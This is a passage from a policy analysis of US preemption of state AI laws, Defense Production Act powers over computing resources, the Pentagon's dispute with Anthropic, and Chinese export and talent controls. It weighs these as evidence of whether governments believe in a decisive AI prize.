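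On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Broadband Breakfast expects the question to pass to a Democratic-majority House in January. A floor would give companies little relief, because they would still have to meet the strictest state's rules.

| Attempt | Outcome by early December 2026 |
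|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, May 2025 | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Clause for the defence bill, November 2025 | House leaders left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | In force, but displaces no state law by itself |
| Colorado lawsuit, April 2026 | State rewrote the law before any ruling |
| Three-year ban in House draft, June 2026 | Democrats rejected it; narrower bill pending |
| FTC statement, July 2026 | Still a proposal in late November |
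| Minnesota lawsuit, July 2026 | Judge left the ban in force; xAI appealed |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not enacted |

The ban proposed in Congress at first covered all state AI laws for ten years, but was later narrowed to cover only a few duties on developers. Meanwhile, states passed more laws. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* that legislators had dropped some broad bills, which governors thought were too hard on the industry, and returned with narrower ones on chatbots and children, AI in the workplace and the prevention of catastrophes.

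### What the state laws require

Few of these laws affect how fast a company can train a leading model. Colorado's original act required impact assessments, disclosures and public summaries of risks, according to Government Technology. Those duties applied to AI that makes decisions about people. Minnesota's ban carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation, but it applies only to products that digitally undress people.

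California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bears more directly on the AI race. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (DLA Piper's *The State AG Dispatch* (2025)). New York's governor signed a similar law days after Trump's order. The two laws are an example of what companies call a patchwork, since California allows 15 days to report most incidents and New York allows 72 hours.

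Reliable figures for the cost of compliance are scarce. A hypothetical company that employed 50 people on state AI rules, at $400,000 each, would spend $20 million a year. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold at which SB 53's main duties begin. For a company spending $20 billion a year on compute, it is equivalent to 0.1 percent of the compute budget.

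Trump's order stresses the burden on start-ups, and Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* also says the order aims to lower compliance costs, particularly for start-ups. That is a reasonable argument for uniform rules, but the largest developers, who can most easily afford lawyers, would probably win a race for lasting dominance.

### Who lobbied and who resisted

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all favoured a national standard that would override state rules. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates. David Sacks led the campaign for preemption inside the White House. After he stepped back in 2026, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council kept pressing Congress for it, according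 to Axios.

Opposition came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general objected to the moratorium in May 2025, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate leaders to drop it in June. Weaver and Cease, in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*, count 36 attorneys general from both parties who wrote to Congress that November against a federal ban on state AI laws. Some opponents still wanted federal regulation. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

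Anthropic had told the government that the first nation to build powerful AI would gain a decisive advantage, which comes close to stating a belief in the prize. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium, the company endorsed SB 53, and in 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Belief in the prize therefore does not reliably lead to support for preemption. Lower costs adequately explain why the other companies supported it.

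Legislators could also support preemption for reasons unrelated to China, such as a dislike of regulation, technology companies in their districts or a belief that national markets need national rules. The Justice Department's case against Colorado rested partly on a cultural dispute. The department challenged the act's exemption for AI that promotes diversity, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon complained of "woke DEI ideology" (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)).

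### The race argument and "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Trump's order makes the race argument that "to win," American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation. The argument assumes that state rules slow the leading companies, that the delay helps China, and that falling behind would do serious harm. It doesn't depend on a decisive prize, because an official who expects AI to bring only a temporary military edge would also want to avoid delay.

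*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the view that any extra month of speed in AI development does more for national security than oversight could. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this view "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions.

The assumption closest to belief in a decisive prize is that a lead will last. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, citing a Stanford report in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. If so, a country that gives up safety rules to gain a few months' lead will soon lose the lead and still be without the rules.

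The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The third is that moving faster makes a country safer. Abiri expects each country's haste to endanger all countries, including itself, first through more cyberattacks and disinformation, then through wider access to biological weapons, and eventually through AGI that nobody can control.

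The point about lasting leads is strong for an ordinary technology but weaker if AI begins to improve itself. At the pace Rendall and colleagues consider, even a two-month lead would equal 20 months of ordinary progress, and the leader might use it to pull further ahead. Someone who expects this would not be reassured by how closely Chinese models followed American ones in 2024. But that person also has the most reason to worry about losing control of AI, which Abiri thinks deregulation makes more likely.

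Supporters of preemption reply that state rules do slow the leading firms, if not yet by much. Each new law takes up engineers' time as well as lawyers', and a single large state could impose severe rules. California nearly did so in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill requiring safety tests and a shutdown mechanism for the most expensive models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Supporters see a moratorium as insurance against the next such bill. That is a fair argument, but governors have so far stopped many of the rules that would slow companies most. By contrast, the federal government's directive of June 2026 took two leading models off the market for nearly three weeks.

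Abiri's objection also applies better to the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules and put nothing in their place, than to the 2026 bills, which would replace some of them with federal audits and duties. A supporter of strong regulation could accept that exchange, and so could a company that only wanted one regulator.

### Whether a losing vote is a costly signal

Federal officials give up little when they preempt state AI laws. State legislatures lose authority, and residents lose protection against biased hiring software or fake nude images. The federal government pays a few lawyers and may even save money if it withholds grants. The officials themselves mainly face quarrels with governors of their own party and lose time they could have spent on other bills.

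The 99 to 1 Senate vote against the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 was humiliating for its supporters, but what it shows about their commitment depends on what they expected. If they expected to win, they did not knowingly accept a humiliating defeat, and even if they knew they would lose, they could still have gained donors' thanks. Cruz and nearly every other supporter gave up the moratorium once it became an obstacle to the tax bill carrying it, which suggests that they cared more about the tax bill. House leaders made a similar choice in December, when they put the defence bill ahead of overriding state laws.

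Trump's decision to carry on after these defeats is better evidence, since by then Republican governors plainly opposed him. Suppose the political damage from the quarrel was equivalent to losing $1 billion more than the industry's gratitude was worth to Trump, and he thought preemption would raise the American chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. By the earlier algebra, he would have to value the prize at more than $1 trillion. It seems more likely that the gratitude was worth more to him than the damage, in which case his decision is not evidence about the prize. After losing in Congress, Trump also turned to politically easier methods, using an order, a memorandum and a draft statement, none of which required senators to go on the record.

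### The state power that the order spared

In the order, Trump told the advisers drafting the statute not to propose overriding state laws on data centres and computing infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A government that thought states were endangering a decisive lead would probably start with their power over data centres, because a state can delay a model far more by refusing a site or a power line than by requiring a disclosure form. The order gave the same exemption to state laws on child safety and to states' own purchases of AI.

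There were practical reasons for the exemption. Zoning is one of the powers local governments guard most closely, and building on federal land can avoid some counties' rules. The exemption also made the order easier for Republican governors to accept. But it left states free to use their most effective means of slowing AI, and the backlash of 2026 has made them more likely to use it.

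## Government claims on computing power

A state or county can stop a data centre from opening, but it has little say over whose work runs there afterwards. The federal government could move its own work, or that of a company it favours, to the front of the queue. Private companies own most of the AI computing power in the United States, and in 2026 their customers have wanted more of it than they could get. The government would pay only for the time it used, and the displaced customers would bear most of the losses.

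A government has fewer ordinary reasons to claim computing power than to use any of the other four levers. Faster permits please builders, and chip bans please people who distrust China, but hardly anyone gains when officials take machines away from paying customers. An official who thought a few months could decide the balance of power might do it anyway, much as Roosevelt's officials diverted steel from other war work to the atomic bomb.

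### The steps of a rated order

The main legal tool is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defence orders ahead of others. The original Act of 1950 also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A president can therefore use the Act to tell a data centre's owner whom to serve first, but not to seize the data centre.

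A programme qualifies for rated orders when the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security finds in writing that it needs priority for national defence. The Commerce Department then authorises particular buyers to put ratings on their orders. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQ *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), those buyers can include private companies. The US government could use these ratings to let one AI laboratory get chips or cloud computing ahead of its competitors.

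The Department of Commerce's *Processing Defense Priorities and Allocation System (DPAS) Rated Orders* (2025) sets out what happens next:

1. The buyer sends an order with a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defence. If any of these is missing, the order has no priority.
2. The seller has 15 working days to answer an order with the ordinary DO rating, or 10 for the higher DX rating. It must accept unless it can't meet the date, and then it must offer the earliest date it can. Earlier promises to unrated customers are no excuse. It may refuse a buyer who rejects its usual terms, or an order for something it doesn't supply.
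3. The seller delays any unrated order that gets in the way, even if the goods are ready for delivery. A DX order also displaces DO orders.
4. The seller puts the same rating on its own orders to American suppliers, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

The seller can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order, except to recover the extra cost of meeting the delivery date. Customers whose orders are pushed back can't win damages, because the Act protects a seller that complies.

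Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips, of which customers have booked 90,000, and the Pentagon places a rated order for 40,000. The company would hand over its 10,000 idle chips and take the other 30,000 from its customers. At $3 per chip per hour, the Pentagon would pay about $86 million a month. Buying 40,000 chips at $35,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, not counting buildings and power, and the Pentagon would have to wait for them.

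Ratings have no legal force abroad. A rated order could bind Nvidia, which decides in California who gets its AI chips, but not the Taiwanese factories that make most of them. According to the Bureau's answers, American buyers can ask the Pentagon for help in getting supplies sooner from 17 countries, including South Korea and Japan but not Taiwan.

A company can also refuse to supply what it doesn't sell. A cloud company that rents out chips would probably have to accept the Pentagon's order, but a laboratory that sells only its models' answers might refuse to give up the cluster it trains them on. To get that cluster, officials would probably need an allocation order, which can control how companies distribute a scarce good or service.

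The legal test for allocation is stricter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president has to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. It has made little use of the power since, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which draws on work by the former military appeals judge James Baker.

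### What officials have used the Act for

The government first used the Defense Production Act on AI companies to get information, not computing power. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used Title VII, which covers information-gathering, to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump cancelled the order in 2025.

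Trump has used the Act freely for other purposes. In June 2026, after a war with Iran had run down American stocks of interceptor missiles, he used it to increase weapons supplies, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In April, two of his decisions under the Act covered grid equipment and large energy projects (Sofi, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, 2026). Data centres could benefit from both, but so could every other electricity user.

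By autumn the administration was directing money under the Act to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026)) and to refineries, in the hope of lowering fuel prices (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). These measures used the Act's spending powers, not its power to put some orders ahead of others. In December the Interior Department issued procedures for rated and allocation orders for energy, adapted from older Energy Department rules, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). Officials could one day use them to give a data centre priority for fuel or electricity.

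In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have made the Act a "general-purpose tool" for helping favoured industries. If that is right, a decision that AI matters to national defence would be weak evidence that the government believes in a decisive prize, since presidents have made similar decisions about heat pumps.

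The Pentagon probably already has a first claim on some computing power, because agencies regularly use ratings to buy software and IT services, according to Rozenshtein. But the quantities are small. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if the full $800 million went to computing power, it would equal about 0.1% of what the largest cloud companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

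In 2026, data centres bought so much memory that phones and computers became more expensive. This shortage gave officials a good occasion to issue an allocation order for memory or AI chips, but none had become public by early December. Officials who wanted AI to come first did not need one, because AI companies were outbidding everyone else. An order would more naturally have helped phone makers.

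### The threat against Anthropic

The government came closest to using Title I on an AI company in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its Claude models. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Act to use its software without its consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), a senior official said the aim was to make the company adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without safeguards.

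Rozenshtein thinks the legal answer depends on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that this was an existing product on different terms, and the Act's language on allocation lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein considers the question open, though the breadth of the language arguably favours the government.

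The Pentagon would have a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain the model, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Forced retraining might also violate the company's right to free speech, if courts treat training choices as expression. But Hegseth didn't need to win in court. Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour.

Anthropic did not give in to this threat, and the Pentagon carried out its other one by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California ruled for it in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Anthropic won again in August (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). On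 3 September a Pentagon official said the label still applied (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)).

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on a model it already had, not more computing power or faster research. Michigan Public (2026) reports that officials planned to keep using the model whatever the company wished. Any defence ministry might want to decide how its own software is used, whether or not it expected a decisive prize. Rozenshtein observes that the two threats contradicted each other, since one rested on Anthropic's technology being essential to national defence and the other on the company being a danger to it. Officials who thought the best models would settle the balance of power would have had a strong reason not to drive away a company that makes them.

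The threat alone drew criticism from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support and weaken the country against China (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)).

### American buyers first

Congress has considered a rule that would give priority to American buyers in general rather than to the government's own orders. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, promoted the GAIN AI Act in 2025 with support from Warren. Before exporting advanced chips to China or other countries under arms embargoes, a seller would have had to certify that it had offered them to American customers first and that none of those customers was still waiting for an order. The seller also couldn't have given foreign buyers better terms.

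The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia objected that its foreign sales didn't deprive American customers of chips, and the White House reportedly urged Congress to reject the idea. Lawmakers left it out of the final law in December. A month later the Commerce Department put a weaker version into its conditions for selling H200 chips to China.

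Passing the GAIN AI Act would have been weak evidence of belief in a prize, because Amazon and Microsoft, which compete for the same chips, supported it for commercial reasons. Its defeat is more informative, because the act would have cost the Treasury almost nothing, and in a shortage every chip sent to China uses memory and factory time that could have gone into one for an American laboratory. A White House that thought every month of American research mattered would have had reason to support the act despite Nvidia's opposition, unless it thought the certificate the act required would change nothing.

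### Computing time in exchange for data and land

The Energy Department has taken a more cooperative approach. It owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, extensive secure land, and scientific data that no company can buy. Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission required the department to list, within 90 days, the federal machines, cloud services and industry partners' computing power that the mission could use. It gave the department no power to demand computing time from a company.

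In December 2025 the department announced cooperation agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies offer models, chips or cloud services and get a chance to work with the national laboratories' scientists and data. The department had announced larger arrangements two months earlier. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, Nvidia and Oracle agreed to help build a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. At Oak Ridge, the chipmaker AMD and its partners would supply new machines and much of the money, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing time.

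The Argonne machine would be worth about $5 billion, assuming roughly $50,000 per chip, including the equipment around it. That is less than 1 percent of what the largest cloud companies are expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The machine could be very useful for physics or medicine without changing who leads in AI.

Both sides gain from these bargains, so they show little about anyone's belief in a prize. A government that expected a decisive race could ask for more, such as the right to take over a whole machine in a crisis, and could make similar demands of the companies building data centres on federal land in Ohio and Kentucky. In its plan for Special Compute Zones, IFP asked companies for better security, not computing time. Its main proposal on sharing compute was to expand a federal pilot that gives researchers access to computing power, so that start-ups could run open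 American models cheaply. Several other governments already buy or subsidise computing power for their own researchers.

### What an order to move compute would show

The purpose of a rated order matters more than its size. A DX rating for a system that helps soldiers interpret satellite images would be ordinary military buying. An order that moved chips from office software and chatbots to research on the next generation of models would have few purposes other than speeding up AI development. Those who lost computing power would include some of the country's richest companies and millions of voters, and they would know whom to blame. Officials would therefore bear much more of the consequences than they do with a chip ban.

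Favouritism is the main alternative explanation. A president might put a friend's company first in the queue for computing power, so an observer would have to allow for that before treating the order as evidence of belief in a decisive AI prize. An order that hurt the president's allies, or spread the computing power among rival laboratories, would be stronger evidence.

Even a government that firmly believes in a decisive AI prize might not order companies to shift computing power to research, because they are already racing. Suppose a laboratory uses half its computing power for research, as in Gan's baseline, and half to serve customers. An order moving half of the customers' share to research would give researchers 1.5 times as much computing power. If progress grows with the square root of computing power, the laboratory would move about 1.22 times as fast and finish a 24-month race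 in under 20 months.

The laboratory would also lose about half of its income from customers, which helps pay for next year's data centres. That might not matter over a few months, but in a five-year race the laboratory could end up with less computing power than if the government had left it alone. The order therefore makes most sense to officials who think the race is nearly over. They would also have to accept the extra risk of catastrophe that faster research brings in Gan's model, so a cautious official might decide against the order even if they thought the end was close.

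If a government has not ordered compute taken from paying customers for research, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't believe in a decisive prize. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 governments believe in one, and that 10 percent of believers and 0.5 percent of the others would give such an order. Then 20 believers and four others would give it, so seeing the order should raise the estimate of belief from 20 to 83 percent, while not seeing it should lower the estimate only to about 18 percent. The absence of an order would be stronger evidence if officials expected the race to end within months. If half of all believers would then give the order, its absence would lower the estimate to 11 percent.

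### Steps that would keep the option open

Some preparations would be far easier for officials than taking anyone's computing power, so their absence is better evidence of doubt. A government that might need to redirect compute quickly should want to know who has it and what they use it for. Biden's reporting rule would have supplied part of that information, but Trump cancelled the rule. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements with industry, which could settle in advance which companies would give up machines and in what order. A secret plan of this kind may exist, but the government would still need the legal power to carry it out.

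That power is due to expire soon, on 11 December 2026. A stopgap spending law moved the date from 30 September (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and Trump signed it on 2 September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Congress had earlier let the Act lapse in October and November 2025, when agencies could not award new rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's guide, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

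The House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act until 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president who wanted to claim computing power could still declare an emergency, as Trump did for energy on the first day of his second term, but would have to do so openly. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

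Lapses in the Act are a poor guide to how much Congress thinks is at stake, since an earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the whole Gulf War. The president's conduct is easier to interpret. Renewing the Act on time and restoring the reporting rule would cost little and anger few voters, and a president who thought the federal government might soon need to redirect the country's AI chips would have good reason to press for both.

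## The same measures in China and other countries

The five levers are weak evidence that Washington believes in a decisive AI prize if governments that expect no such prize also use them, for example by speeding up data centre projects or restricting technology exports. China has adopted close equivalents of several American measures, although researchers disagree about whether its leaders believe in a prize. Britain and the European Union have also adopted some, though they have no realistic hope of overtaking either superpower.

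### Turning away Nvidia's chips

In July 2025, just as Washington was letting Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. In September the regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Later that autumn, officials reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was at an early stage. When Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200, Beijing held up imports and then reportedly approved a limited number of the chips for a few big companies.

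The provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also reportedly cut power bills by up to half for data centres that run on domestic chips, but not for those that run on foreign ones. Chinese chips need roughly 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. An operator that uses 40 percent more electricity at half the price still pays 30 percent less for electricity than it would with Nvidia chips at the full price.

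The discount is cheap for the state. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year uses about 876 million kilowatt-hours. At an ordinary price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, halving the bill costs about $26 million a year. Doing the same for a hundred such centres would cost about $2.6 billion a year.

Doing without Nvidia is far more expensive. Chinese AI companies are already short of computing power, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a Brookings Institution scholar's testimony to a House committee. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Beijing makes the shortage worse by turning away chips, and its own AI companies bear most of the loss.

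In return, Chinese chipmakers gain customers. According to Chan, they supplied nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 percent before 2023.

Washington offered to sell H200 chips to China and Beijing hesitated to accept them, which is hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive prize. If both governments had thought these chips could decide who gained lasting dominance, Washington should have refused to sell them and Beijing should have bought as many as it could.

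The earlier algebra also applies to Beijing's choice. Suppose officials thought that unrestricted purchases would raise China's chance of winning by one percentage point, and that saving the orders for Chinese chipmakers was worth $20 billion. Restricting purchases would then imply that they valued the prize at less than $2 trillion, after allowing for the chance that it doesn't exist. That limit no longer follows if they feared that Washington would let China become dependent and then cut off supplies just before the race ended. Officials who firmly believed in the prize but expected a long race might therefore also refuse the chips.

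By the end of November 2026, H200 shipments had halted. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted analysts who took this calmly. One thought that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could already handle many of the tasks involved in running existing models. Another, Xiang Ligang, expected the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for quite some time, but thought China could match or beat the United States at making AI affordable. These views fit an expectation that AI will matter mainly through wide use, though a state newspaper also has reason to sound calm.

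### Rare earths as a means of retaliation

China's nearest equivalent to the American chip controls is its licensing of rare earths. On 9 October 2025 the commerce ministry announced controls on rare earth materials, equipment and technology, and on lithium batteries and very hard industrial materials. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), some of the rules covered goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology. DIGITIMES's *Beijing tightens tech controls, linking rare earths to AI and national security* reported that a foreign product needed a licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of its value, and that exports linked to advanced chips and AI faced closer scrutiny.

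Despite the mention of AI, the timing suggests retaliation. A ministry spokesman presented the controls partly as a reply to the American rule on firms owned by listed companies. According to Chambers (2026), a legal guide, Beijing suspended them on 7 November 2025, just as Washington set that rule aside. The law firm Pillsbury noted that Beijing could bring the controls back because the legal framework stayed in place. China had used the same method in April 2025, when it required licences for seven rare earths in response to Trump's tariffs.

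These controls reduce China's exports and, over time, its influence. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo (2025) expects Western countries to rebuild entire supply chains for rare earths and other critical minerals, which would leave China with less to withhold in the next dispute. Beijing's willingness to accept these losses shows that it cared about American trade measures, but it would have had the same reason to retaliate if the measures had concerned steel.

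### Keeping engineers at home

China's limits on foreign travel by AI specialists are its measure most like wartime secrecy. Since early 2026 the authorities have restricted trips abroad by leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September they began telling some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *China's authorities restrict foreign travel by AI specialists* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

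New Chinese rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop people from leaving the country if they are suspected of breaking export or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports, as background, that China and the United States accuse each other of stealing AI capabilities.

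Chinese officials also worried about losing whole companies. Their concern grew after Meta bought the AI company Manus for about $2 billion, and Beijing eventually made Meta undo the deal.

These limits could drive away some of the talent China wants to keep. Bloomberg's reporters thought specialists with global ambitions might have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. Founders who can't sell to a foreign buyer also have less reason to start a company in China. The rules have alarmed ordinary citizens and foreign businesses too, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Unlike a discount on electricity, the travel limits risk losing talent that Chinese AI badly needs, so they are the best evidence among China's measures that officials consider the technology unusually important.

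Yet China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and employees of state-owned companies, according to Jeong (2026) in *China tightens control of key AI and chip talent*, a Korean account of the same Bloomberg report. Nuclear scientists know things that affect the balance of power, but most employees of state-owned companies do not. Officials have extended an existing control to private engineers, which takes less conviction than inventing a new one.

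### The draft controls on 23 AI technologies

In June 2026 Chinese officials began private talks about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, and the talks covered their unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

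The commerce and science ministries published a much milder draft on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled technology exports, banning 14 and requiring licences for 26. AI accounts for 23 of the 40, solar power for 12 and biotechnology for five.

The bans on AI technology are narrow. They would cover core technologies of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They would also cover software that uses AI to write and alter malicious code. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence, as would designs for AI chips with stacked components.

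The exemptions matter more to most companies. *Commerce ministry explains the revision of the export catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes how the ministry would treat different ways of taking AI abroad.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
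| Shares technology that is already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Makes restricted AI technology open-source | Near-automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Exports malware-writing AI | Banned |

Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day the draft appeared. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The ministries had consulted the main companies beforehand, their spokesperson said in Phoenix's *Commerce ministry spokesperson answers questions on revising the catalogue* (2026). So far the draft has caused Beijing few problems beyond paperwork and some worry among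 foreign users of Chinese models.

The draft is poor evidence of belief in a decisive AI prize, because it treats AI much like other industries in which China is strong. It would ban exports of technology for making perovskite solar cells, a promising new type, as well as exports of AI that writes malware. The ministry called the revision routine and said it had adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001. Cui Fan, an economist quoted by Global Times, wanted to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies, and pointed out that the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and South Korea also control technology exports.

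Officials have so far not chosen the stricter option of keeping China's best models at home. A government that thought those models could win lasting dominance would presumably keep them there, whereas this draft would allow their open release. But China's models trail the best American ones by several months or more, so publishing them gives American laboratories little that they lack. China's openness is therefore weaker evidence against belief in a decisive prize than the same policy would be in the leading country.

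The motive behind even the mild version is unclear. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, from the Stanford forum DigiChina, an expert commenting on the talks in July could not tell whether they arose from concern about AI escaping human control or about know-how leaking abroad.

### The dispute over what Beijing believes

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, but others may be exaggerating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that stand to gain from it.

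Triolo, who has followed Chinese technology policy for years, thought in 2025 that officials in Beijing certainly knew the American argument for a decisive prize but had probably not thought through its implications. If so, they could change their minds more quickly than officials who had considered the argument and rejected it. Triolo warns that if Beijing came to believe American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island in ways it otherwise would not.

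Chan, who gives the fullest account of Beijing's aims, finds that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology for improving the rest of the economy and do not aim at AGI. The national AI plan of 2017 and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative promote its use in manufacturing, health care, research, education and public services. Robots are a particular priority because China already makes the batteries, sensors and motors they need. In terms of Gan's model, officials with this outlook would assign most of AI's value to the part that every competitor keeps.

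Company leaders sound more ambitious. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made it the company's primary objective. But someone can want AGI without expecting it to bring dominance. The paper distinguishes a "dominance doctrine", which closely matches prize belief, from a "replacement doctrine", under which AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance of power. An executive who held the replacement doctrine would still have strong commercial reasons to pursue AGI.

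Official Chinese language is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping strongly supported AI development and open-source models. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) interprets Xi's remarks to mean that China would compete hard while putting stability ahead of near-term gains. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told visitors to the conference that the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

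The contrary case rests more on strategic reasoning than on statements. In the CSIS paper that described the hope of a "hundred-year dynasty", Barath Harithas expects Beijing to pool its chips so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the Americans. Harithas also expects it to conceal its progress, perhaps by hiding data centres among aluminium smelters, whose huge power consumption would disguise theirs. These predictions are inferred from what a planner in Beijing ought to do under American controls, so the paper offers no direct evidence of what planners there think. But it exposes a weakness in the sceptics' case, which relies on public behaviour that would look much the same if Beijing had a well-hidden programme.

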